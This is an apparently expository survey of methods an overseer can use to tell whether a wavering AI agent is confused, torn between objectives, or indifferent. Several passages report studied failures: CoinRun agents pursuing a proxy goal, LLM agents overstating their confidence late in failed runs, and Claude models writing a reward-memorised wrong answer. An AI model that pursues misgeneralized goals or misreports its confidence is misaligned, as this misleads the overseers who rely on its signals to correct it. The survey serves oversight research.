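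The test shows that disagreement can detect unfamiliar states, but an agent in an unfamiliar state isn't necessarily confused about which action to choose. At the start of each Ant episode, the robot is briefly in the air, and the members' estimates of the state's value differ widely. But Bykovets and colleagues observe that any action may be about equally good until the robot lands. Disagreement about the state's value would therefore raise a false alarm, much like the one-legged Hopper's high entropy in mid-air, and the overseer would need the members' action values to dismiss it.

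### Estimators for language-model agents

For language-model agents, the evidence is weaker and mostly concerns measures that need less compute than ensembles. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three of these measures on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which a second language model plays the customer. Two used the probabilities of the agent's tokens, and the third was the confidence the agent reported when asked. The researchers averaged each measure over the whole conversation and tried to use it to predict whether GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 would complete retail and telecom tasks.

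The twelve scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is again guessing. GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks scored highest. On those tasks, the token-based uncertainty also fell faster towards the end of failed conversations than of successful ones, so an overseer who took falling uncertainty as a good sign would have been misled. Oh and colleagues argue that such averages ignore what agents do to reduce their uncertainty, such as asking the customer a question or checking a database.

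Lin and colleagues ran a stricter test by asking whether an agent's confidence adds anything to the number of steps it has taken. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and its estimated chance of completing the task. They also multiplied the step confidences together to get a second forecast. One task was to answer questions using facts from several documents, in at most six steps. The other was ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The scores show how well each forecast distinguished successful runs from failures:

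| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

No measure worked consistently. The product of step confidences was the best of the agents' own signals in all three tests, but on household tasks it did no better than the number of steps. Counting steps worked there because failing agents tended to continue until they ran out of time. Llama's stated chance of success tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, answered the same questions as Qwen2.5-32B. Both of its confidence measures ranked its runs better than the step count did, but they badly overstated its chances of success.

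All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. In the last ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen's stated chance of success was 42 percentage points too high on average, and Llama's was 83 points too high. Both models' stated confidence in their first mistaken action also averaged about 85%. An overseer who stepped in only when an agent's stated confidence was low would often have acted too late.

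Lin and colleagues did not test ensembles or repeated sampling, so their results don't show whether disagreement would have predicted failure better than the measures they used. It would have taken more computation, since drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps means generating 500 actions. Their measures, like those of Oh and colleagues, were meant to predict failure, not to explain it. A step count may indicate that a run is going badly, but it can't show whether the agent is confused or has two good options.

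Lin and colleagues describe two methods that come closer to identifying the cause. One rewrites a request in several clearer ways and runs the model on each version. If its answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the original request was ambiguous and the agent should ask the user to clarify. If the answers still vary when the request is clear, the model may lack knowledge and should look it up. This method could help with vague requests such as the one to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, where Yagubyan's agents varied most.

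The other method trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations. Such classifiers can distinguish unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer, a difference that the model's output probabilities may not show. But Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a classifier trained on factual questions can also judge actions in long tasks.

### When the members share a mistake

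Disagreement among an ensemble's members can't reveal an error that they all make. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation σ, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The spread among the members is then about σ√(1 − ρ), while the error of their average never falls below σ√ρ, however many members there are. With a correlation of 0.9, the members differ by only 0.32σ, but their average is typically wrong by at least 0.95σ. An overseer who used the spread to estimate the error would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

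Errors like these are likely when the training data fits more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent earned the same reward whether it learned to collect the coin or to run to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran straight past it, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

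Training ten such agents from different starting points might not help. Nothing in the data favours the coin over the end of the level, and if running right is easier to learn, all ten may learn it. They would then agree completely in the levels where they are wrong. Adding fixed random networks, as Hoel and colleagues did, might make the agents disagree somewhat when the coin appears in a new place, but it could also make them disagree over harmless changes such as a new background.

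In later work on CoinRun, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues compared several rules for when a PPO agent should ask a supervisor to take over. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the rules that relied on the agent's internal state tended to trigger only after the agent had made its mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent had no uncertainty about the coin for these rules to detect.

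Language models may have the same problem, since many learn from similar text. Lin and colleagues warn that agreement between agents with a shared training history may reflect correlated errors instead of independent support. Repeated runs of one model can also share errors, as Mehta's agents did.

To catch a mistake that all the members share, the overseer needs information they were not trained on. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin placed away from the end of the level would be enough to expose the mistake. The overseer can also write down several goals that fit the training data and score the agent's options under each, as in the earlier test with the vase. The goals of running to the end and collecting the coin give the same scores in the training levels but very different scores once the coin has moved.

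### When several methods are valid

The opposite failure is disagreement without confusion. Oh and colleagues list it among the field's open problems and call it "intrinsic solution multiplicity". When an agent's choice at some step is highly uncertain, the agent may be unable to identify the right action, or several actions may be right. For example, a flight-booking agent could ask first for the customer's travel dates or budget. Half its runs might start with dates and half with budget, and all might end with the same booking.

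Grouping answers by meaning helps with text. Researchers often draw about ten answers, use a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" then count as one answer. Actions are harder to group because they have to be compared by their consequences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that two identical requests to an online service may have different effects if something has changed in between.

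An overseer can get round this by running rollouts from each of the booking agent's opening questions and comparing how often they lead to the right flight and how much time and money they take. If the results are similar, the disagreement is harmless, however evenly the runs are split. If they differ, the overseer still has to check whether one question is simply better or whether the better choice depends on something the agent could find out, such as whether this customer cares more about the price or the date.

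## Is the agent torn between conflicting objectives?

An agent is torn when one objective strongly favours one action and another objective strongly favours the other. The two preferences cancel when the agent adds them up, so the conflict isn't visible in its overall action values. An overseer can detect the conflict by keeping a separate action value for each objective.

### One action value per objective

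A reward function is often a sum of several parts, but most training methods use only the total. A hospital robot, for example, might earn points for fast deliveries and lose points for endangering patients. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an agent with a separate learner for each part of the reward. Each learner estimates action values for its part, and a central arbiter adds the estimates and takes the action with the highest total.

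If objective i has weight wᵢ and action value Qᵢ, the total is

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The difference in value between actions A and B then splits in the same way:

gapᵢ(s) = Qᵢ(s, A) − Qᵢ(s, B)

Q(s, A) − Q(s, B) = Σ wᵢ gapᵢ(s)

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the list of separate gaps to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The same list can explain why an agent has no preference. For the robot that splits its choices evenly between corridors A and B, with a weight of ½ on each objective, the gaps are:

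| Case | Gap on speed | Gap on safety | Weighted sum | Weighted sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | +10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

In the confusion case, the robot expects the corridors to be equally fast and equally safe on average, so both gaps are zero, as in the tie. The overseer can identify the conflict by splitting the values by objective, but still needs the value of information to tell confusion from a tie.

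The overseer should compare the gaps rather than the raw values. If the robot earns 100 for delivering the medicine by either corridor, delivery has by far the largest action value but doesn't affect the choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) defines a score called influence, which measures how much the agent's choice would change if the designers removed one part of the reward. A part whose value is large but nearly the same for every action has little influence. But a part can also have little influence because another part outweighs it, so low influence doesn't rule out a conflict.

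Their method treats the entropy bonus in SAC as another part of the reward. This would have helped in the earlier two-step example, where the total difference of 0.3 hid a reward gap of about 2 in favour of the good state and an entropy gap of about 2.3 in favour of the bad one.

Learning several action values is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method did worse than ordinary SAC, but with two changes to the training, it did slightly better on average across eight control tasks.

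### Measuring the conflict

Let support be the total of the weighted gaps that favour A, and opposition the total size of those that favour B. The amount of conflict is the smaller of the two:

conflict(s) = min(support, opposition) = ½ (Σ |wᵢ gapᵢ| − |Σ wᵢ gapᵢ|)

This is ½ (10 − 0) = 5 for the torn robot and 0 for the robot in the tie. It measures how much worse the agent's best available action is than an imaginary action that combines the better result on each objective. A corridor that was both fast and empty would be worth 10, but the robot can get only 5.

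The formula has the same form as the value of information, with weights in place of probabilities, and the result is 5, the same as for the confused robot. But the torn robot can't recover those 5 points by gathering information. It would need another option, such as a third corridor or waiting until the patients have left corridor A.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, use support and opposition to study the predictions of statistical models, where some features of a case count for the prediction and others against it. Their conflict score is a ratio:

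C = 2 × min(support, opposition) / (support + opposition)

The conflict score runs from 0, when there is only support or only opposition, to 1, when the two are equal. Support of 3 and opposition of 1 give a net score of 2, as do support of 52 and opposition of 50, but the conflict score is 0.5 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

The ratio helps compare states with different scales of reward, but it is 1 even when the weighted gaps are as small as +0.01 and −0.01. An overseer should therefore check that the amount of conflict exceeds the smallest difference that matters. Noise also inflates this amount. In a true tie with two objectives, if the error in each weighted gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the measured conflict averages about 0.23 instead of 0.

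The list of gaps can be hard to read when there are many objectives. The reward for the video game Dota 2, for instance, has more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to the few reasons that settle the choice. Suppose corridor A is better than B by 6 on speed, 3 on battery use and 1 on wear, but worse by 6.5 on safety and 0.5 on noise, with the weights already included. A's disadvantages total 7. Its two largest advantages, speed and battery use, total 9, which is enough to outweigh them. Speed alone is not enough, because its 6 is less than the 6.5 for safety. The short explanation is that speed and battery use together outweigh safety. The robot prefers A by 3 overall, but the amount of conflict is 7.

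### Ambivalence and neutrality

Psychologists who study attitudes have long faced the same problem, because a person who chooses the midpoint of a scale from "very negative" to "very positive" may have no strong feelings or strong feelings both ways. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* discusses a 2017 European survey of attitudes to robots, in which the average answer was close to the midpoint. The survey's scales didn't let people express mixed feelings, so the average could reflect widespread indifference or widespread ambivalence.

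The usual remedy is to ask two questions, one about how positive the thing is and one about how negative, and to tell people to ignore the other side each time. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* gives the most common way of combining the answers:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P and N are the positive and negative ratings. The index is 5 if both are 5, 0 if both are 0, and −2.5 if one is 5 and the other is 0. An overseer could put support and opposition into this formula and get the same ordering for the torn robot, the tied robot and a robot with a clear preference.

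According to *Beyond the bipolar*, ambivalent attitudes are highly volatile. An indifferent person's answer may change just as easily, so instability alone doesn't distinguish ambivalence from indifference.

### Whose weights?

The designers gave speed and safety equal weight, but the overseer may disagree. If the overseer's weight on speed is 0.8, corridor A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and corridor B is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The robot goes on choosing each corridor half the time, because its own weights haven't changed:

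| Overseer's weight on speed | Value of A | Value of B | Average loss from a 50/50 split | Amount of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The conflict between the objectives is greatest at the weight where wavering between the corridors does no harm, and the overseer can't improve the outcome there by choosing a corridor for the robot. At the other two weights, wavering makes the outcome worse by an average of 3 per trip, so the overseer has a good reason to correct it.

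To make this judgement, the overseer only needs to know whether the right weight on speed is above or below 0.5, because Corridor A is better whenever it is above. If A were better by 10 on speed and worse by only 2 on safety, the break-even weight on speed would fall to 2/12, or about 0.17, and more overseers would agree on A. Some people have no settled weight, and for them the total has no definite value.

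MacGlashan and colleagues note that designers can change the weights without relearning the separate action values. But those values apply only if the agent keeps following its current policy. A robot retrained with new weights might act differently for the rest of the trip, so the recalculated totals might not apply to it.

Weights also can't guarantee that one objective always comes first. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a low-priority objective can still determine the choice if its rewards are large enough. A large enough speed bonus would send the robot past the frail patients every time. If safety has strict priority, the overseer should compare the corridors on safety alone and use speed only to break ties. Corridor B is then the right choice, and a robot that splits evenly between the corridors is wrong half the time.

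### Learners that ignore each other

Separate action values can mislead an overseer if each learner calculates them as if the agent will later serve only that learner's objective. Suppose a robot can wait or run one of two errands, each worth 10, and the task ends after one errand. Each errand has its own learner, which values waiting as if the robot will run that errand next. With a discount factor of 0.99, each learner values waiting at 9.9. The arbiter's total is therefore 19.8 for waiting and 10 for either errand, so the robot waits forever and earns nothing.

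*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor and compares it to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. But the robot's problem doesn't depend on a tie. If the errands were worth 10 and 6, waiting would still appear to be worth 15.84, and the robot would never run the first errand even though it is clearly the better one. If the robot can move among several similar states, it may keep moving instead of standing still and never finish an errand, which looks just like dithering.

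The arbiter adds up the highest value available for each objective separately, when it should use the highest combined value that a single course of action can achieve. Before discounting, this sum overstates the value of the next state by 20 − 10 = 10, which is the amount of conflict between the two errands. Putting off the choice therefore looks more attractive the more the objectives conflict.

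The remedy is for every learner to assume that the agent will do what the arbiter chooses. Russell and Zimdars showed that the combined policy is optimal if each learner uses Sarsa, which values an action by what the agent actually does next. It can be suboptimal if each learner uses ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will next take the best action for that learner. Sarsa's drawback for an overseer is that its values also reflect the agent's random exploration during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update each learner with the action that has the highest total value. They proved that in small problems, where the agent can store a value for every state and action, the separate values converge to the correct ones for the best overall policy.

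One experiment tested agents in a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. An agent with independent learners reached the cell directly below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. This happened because its learner for gold had learned that the agent could still collect gold after bumping into the wall, whereas taking the treasure would end the game. An overseer looking at the agent's action values might have concluded that it was torn between gold and treasure, but those values were based on a plan it was never going to carry out. The agents whose learners took account of one another went straight to the best treasure.

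### Scoring rollouts by objective

If a language-model agent has no action values, the overseer can again use rollouts, scoring each one separately on each objective. For a coding agent choosing between installing an update at once and testing it first, the overseer might score how long each rollout took and whether anything broke.

Detecting a conflict takes far fewer rollouts than confirming a near-tie. If one action is 50 percentage points more likely to finish on time but also 50 points more likely to break something, 16 rollouts of each action give about an 80% chance of detecting each difference. A combined score would show almost no difference between the actions.

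### Principles that contradict each other

Developers often train language models to follow a specification, a document that sets out principles for their behaviour. Two of these principles can call for different responses to the same request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values. In one such request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

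The researchers collected responses to more than 300,000 scenarios from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A language model rated how far each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Like the attitude researchers, they used a separate scale for each side. The disagreement score for a scenario is

D = max(SD of the ratings on value 1, SD of the ratings on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. Most of the twelve models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

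Zhang and colleagues then checked whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published specification. Three language models from different developers judged each response, and the majority decided. A flag in the table means that they found the response non-compliant or couldn't clearly tell:

| Outcome for the five responses | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
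|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most. If five very different responses all break the specification, perhaps no response could satisfy it. For example, some requests were for information that might be dangerous but might also serve legitimate research. Answering broke a safety principle, and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

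Even so, at least one response passed in about 95% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, and all five passed in 17.9%. In one of these, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. Every model refused, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not. The specification allowed both, so much of the disagreement may come from freedom to choose rather than from contradictory principles.

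The figures also depend heavily on the judges. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses, and the other two judges flagged about 36%. Among the scenarios with the highest disagreement, all five responses failed in 9.7% when a majority of judges had to flag a response, but in 49.4% when one judge's flag was enough.

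Disagreement between models is weak evidence of conflict within any one of them, because each may have a settled but different ranking of the two values. Models can also behave identically when their objectives conflict. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a contradiction here between the specification's requirement of factual accuracy and its provision that models will present any point of view on request.

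An overseer could look for conflict within a single model by sending it the same request many times and rating each response on both values. If half the responses strongly favour one value and half the other, the model is probably torn. If every response gets middling ratings on both, the model has settled on a compromise.

### Answer thrashing

Errors in training data can produce what looks much like inner conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning during training alternates between two answers. In one transcript, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres but then wrote 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident," later suggested that a demon had possessed it, and gave 48 as its final answer.

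The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed 48, so the model had earned more reward for the wrong answer. Anthropic found evidence that the model had memorised 48. They used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that produced it, and traced the written 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active when the model read the problem statement. They also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to the problem statement, and it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

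This looks more like a habit clashing with a calculation than a conflict between two goals. In the corridor case, each option has something in its favour, but the only thing in favour of 48 is that the model earned reward for it in the past. The "say 48" feature was active before the model had calculated anything, and in the published excerpts the model treats 48 as a slip and never argues that it would earn more reward. This makes it less likely that the model was torn between being right and being rewarded. Changing the triangle's measurements would help test this. If the model still wrote 48 when the right answer was 30, memory would be the likely cause.

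In an interview before release, one instance of the model described thrashing as a conflict "between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". This fits the habit explanation, though Anthropic considers such interviews an imperfect source of evidence. Anthropic also found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long pieces of reasoning without apparent distress, so it would make a poor detector.

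*Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same behaviour in that model. It occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. In one case the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although it had concluded that the answer was 405 or 810, so it may have been both unsure of the right answer and unable to stop writing a wrong one. In another, it tried to type one variable name in a program but kept producing a different one, which served no obvious goal. The model usually recovered but occasionally gave up and returned no answer.

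The cause matters because the remedies differ. Reweighting the model's objectives wouldn't fix the triangle problem, but correcting the answer in the training data would remove the source of the habit. Anthropic didn't see this kind of distress in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

### Inconsistent and consistent failures

Repeated runs can show whether an agent fails in a different way each time or always makes the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

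error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the agent's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results vary around that average. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while an agent that behaves erratically has high variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

For coding tasks, they measured the error from the unit tests that the agent's program passed. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the error is the squared distance from 1:

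| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that rarely fails scores higher than one that fails half the time. An overseer should therefore always read the ratio together with the total error.

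Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. That share was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of errors in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it tended to account for a larger share, but that trend was noisy.

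Like entropy, variance doesn't show why an agent is inconsistent. The method also needs a known right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer, and when objectives conflict, the right answer depends on how they are weighted. For example, a robot that always takes corridor A makes no error if speed has a weight of 0.8, but its error is pure bias if the weight is 0.2.

### Conflict without wavering

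An agent can face a serious conflict and still choose the same action almost every time. Suppose corridor A is 10 points better than the alternative on speed and 9 points worse on safety, and each objective has a weight of 0.5. The weighted gaps are +5 and −4.5, so A is ahead by only 0.5. A robot with a temperature of 0.1 still takes A 99.3% of the time, giving up 4.5 weighted points of safety on each of those trips.

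A low conflict score isn't proof that a decision is sound, either. Opoku and Banahene tested whether conflict could identify mistakes among predictions that a model had made with high confidence. They took the more confident half of its predictions and compared the quarter with the least conflict to the quarter with the most:

| Data | Error rate, least conflict | Error rate, most conflict |
|---|---|---|
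| Diabetes | 5.0% | 17.7% |
| Heart disease | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| German credit | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Credit-card default | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| Bank marketing | 17.6% | 0.7% |

In the medical data, high conflict was a warning sign. In the two larger sets of financial data, the confident mistakes occurred mostly in cases where nearly all the evidence pointed the same way. Opoku and Banahene suggest that the model had learned a coherent but wrong account of those cases, though they haven't proved it. These were simple statistical models, not agents, and the conflict was between features of a case rather than between objectives.

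Something similar could easily happen to an agent. The robot that would drive through a vase had no conflict between its objectives, because its reward had no term for the vase. An overseer can measure conflict only between listed objectives. Before using conflict to decide which states to review, the overseer should check past decisions to see whether high conflict goes with more mistakes.

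## Can a small change to one option reveal the cause?

If an agent values two options equally, slightly improving one should decide the choice. An overseer can make one option a little better and offer the choice again. If the agent still splits its choices evenly, it probably didn't value the options equally, and it may be confused or have conflicting objectives. This sweetening test requires only the agent's choices, not a list of objectives or a second model. Its main weakness is that it can show that a preference is unsettled without showing why. Some badly confused agents also behave just like agents that value the options equally.

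### The small-improvement argument

The test comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the careers can't be equally good either.

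Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and gives its general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The argument works because equally good things are interchangeable in comparisons. If two sticks have the same length, any stick longer than one is longer than the other. Versions of the argument that concern preferences are older than Raz's. The encyclopedia traces them to Leonard Savage in 1954 and Duncan Luce in 1958. Luce's work on choice also lies behind the softmax rule.

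*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a person who has no preference between A and B, and still has none after "mild sweetening", a small improvement to either one. An overseer should sweeten each option in turn, because if the agent slightly favoured B, sweetening A might only create a tie, whereas sweetening B would make the preference easier to see.

Philosophers disagree about how the two careers compare. Many conclude they are incomparable, but Chang thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small step can't make comparable people incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo, even if neither is more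 creative and they aren't equally creative. Critics reject the claim about small steps. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view the chooser isn't indifferent.

### Ignorance and vagueness

One objection is that the person may not know which career is better. A pay rise that is small compared with that uncertainty wouldn't change the choice. One career could be better, or the two could be exactly equal, without the person being able to tell.

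Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every case. Suppose you have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original, but still not better than the coffee. You seem to know everything relevant, since the question is only how the drinks taste to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee might fade while you drink the tea. Chang answers with the example of two dresses that you can see side by side.

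Taste is a special case, so she also considers an appointments committee that has closely studied two philosophers' work. Its members may have positive evidence that neither candidate has shown more talent, not just a lack of evidence that one has. Anyone who blames ignorance has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

Her most general reply doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. Suppose there are two very different careers, and that enough extra pay would make the first better than the second, while a large enough pay cut would make it worse. Suppose also that a single dollar can never take it from worse to better. Then at some salary it must be neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because then 50 cents more would make the first one better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

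This reasoning resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never makes a man bald and so nobody ever becomes bald. The puzzle arises because "bald" has no sharp boundary, and "better than" may not have one either. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is vague. Chang denies that her cases are merely borderline. John Broome goes further than Espinoza and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability, but his argument relies on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples.

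For an AI agent, ignorance is the more serious objection. Chang's example of the drinks works because each person is the authority on their own taste, but a robot can be wrong about which corridor is blocked. Vagueness matters less in practice, because somebody has to decide the weight on safety whether it is vague or missing.

### Choices from different menus

Economists have turned the argument into a test of consistency across menus, or sets of available options. Under the usual standard, the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that ever chooses x when y is available should also be willing to choose x whenever x is available and it is willing to choose y.

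Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, relaxed this axiom so that it no longer requires an agent to be able to rank every pair of options. Their version applies to an option x on a menu only when, for each option the agent chooses from that menu, the agent also chooses x from at least one menu that includes that option. The agent must then be willing to choose x from the original menu too.

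Suppose the hospital robot can take corridor A, corridor B, or A+, which is corridor A with a slightly shorter route:

| Menu | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| A and B | Takes each half the time |
| A+ and B | Takes each half the time |
| A and A+ | Always takes A+ |
| A, A+ and B | Takes A+ half the time and B half the time |

This breaks the usual axiom. The robot sometimes takes A when B is available and sometimes takes B from the full menu, so under that axiom it should also sometimes take A from the full menu, but it never does. The relaxed axiom allows this because the robot never chooses A over A+. The robot therefore behaves like an agent with sensible but incomplete preferences, which ranks A+ above A but doesn't rank B against either.

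Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, use the same pattern of choices to show when indifference can't explain randomness. If the robot were indifferent between B and A, and between B and A+, it would also have to be indifferent between A and A+. In their account, an agent is indifferent between two options only if it treats them alike in comparison with every other option. A and B fail this test because the robot chooses A+ over A but wavers between A+ and B. An overseer could not discover this by offering only A and B.

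Ok and Tserenjigmid's tests for indifference and indecisiveness consider only whether the agent ever chooses an option, not how often, which seriously limits their use for AI agents. A softmax agent has some chance of choosing every option, however bad, so it always passes the test for indifference. An agent that chooses x over y 99% of the time also passes, although its rare choices of y look more like mistakes. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

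They also consider experimentation, in which an agent knows what it likes best but occasionally tries something else. They do use frequencies here, because such an agent should try better options at least as often as worse ones. Softmax choice also fits this explanation, so an overseer who sees only the pattern of random choices may be unable to tell indifference from experimentation.

### Paying to postpone a choice

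An indifferent person loses nothing by picking at random, so they have no reason to pay for more time. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore proposed that someone who will pay a small price to postpone a decision can't compare the options, as *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) recounts. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports one experiment of this kind. Participants faced 75 choices between lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now". If the final draw landed on a choice they had put off, they had to make it then and pay a fee of half a pound or half a euro.

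A laboratory experiment in St Andrews, Scotland, also gave people a way to express indifference. Its 282 participants worked through 50 menus of two, three or four pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, and could select as many pairs as they liked. A random draw at the end decided which menu counted. Participants who had selected everything on that menu received a random pair and kept a cash bonus of £2.40. Those who had selected only some pairs then picked one from the menu, and lost half the bonus if it wasn't among their earlier selections. Half the participants could also defer a choice, at a cost of 30p if that menu was drawn.

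The analysis compared each person's choices with three models. In one, the person has a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and selects whatever is best. In the other two the ranking is incomplete. The person either selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats, or selects only options at least as good as all the others and defers if there are none. The table counts people whose choices were within about five decisions of matching a model exactly. It leaves out nine people who always deferred or always selected everything:

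| Best-fitting model | Deferral not allowed | Deferral allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete ranking, selects anything unbeaten | 16 | 7 |
| Incomplete ranking, defers if nothing is best | 0 | 37 |
| None of the three | 61 | 61 |

An incomplete ranking was therefore the best explanation for 60 of the 273 people, or 22%. The good fits are unlikely to be due to chance, since even the closest simulated random choosers were about 14 decisions away from fitting any model. Indifference was also common, as 119 of the 151 people who fitted a model made choices that could be read as including at least one real tie.

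The labels were not very stable, though. Among the 74 people who could defer and whose choices fitted a model, only 15 had the same best-fitting model in the first half of the experiment, the second half and overall. Another 17 moved from an incomplete ranking to a complete one. They may have been learning what they liked, in which case their earlier indecision was closer to confusion than to a real inability to compare the options.

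Deferring is also ambiguous. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, writes that people may defer because they can't compare the options, dislike all of them, or face too many. Having too many options doesn't seem to have caused deferral in St Andrews, where people deferred on 12% of menus with two options but only 4% of menus with four.

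An overseer could give an agent a similar option by letting it ask a question for a small penalty. In a tie, the hospital robot should never ask. In the confusion case, it should accept a penalty of up to 5, the value of information, to learn where the obstacle is. But an agent may also ask because it has learned that asking is safe, or never ask because training rewarded it for finishing quickly.

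### Sweetening the corridors

Suppose the overseer improves corridor A enough to raise its value by 0.5. In the confusion case, the improvement applies wherever the obstacle is. In the conflict case, it adds 0.5 to both speed and safety. The average value of A is now 5.5 in all three cases, while B is still worth 5. What happens next depends on how the agent makes decisions:

| How the agent chooses | Chance of A in the tie | Chance of A in the confusion case | Chance of A in the conflict case |
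|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest average value | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax at a temperature of 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
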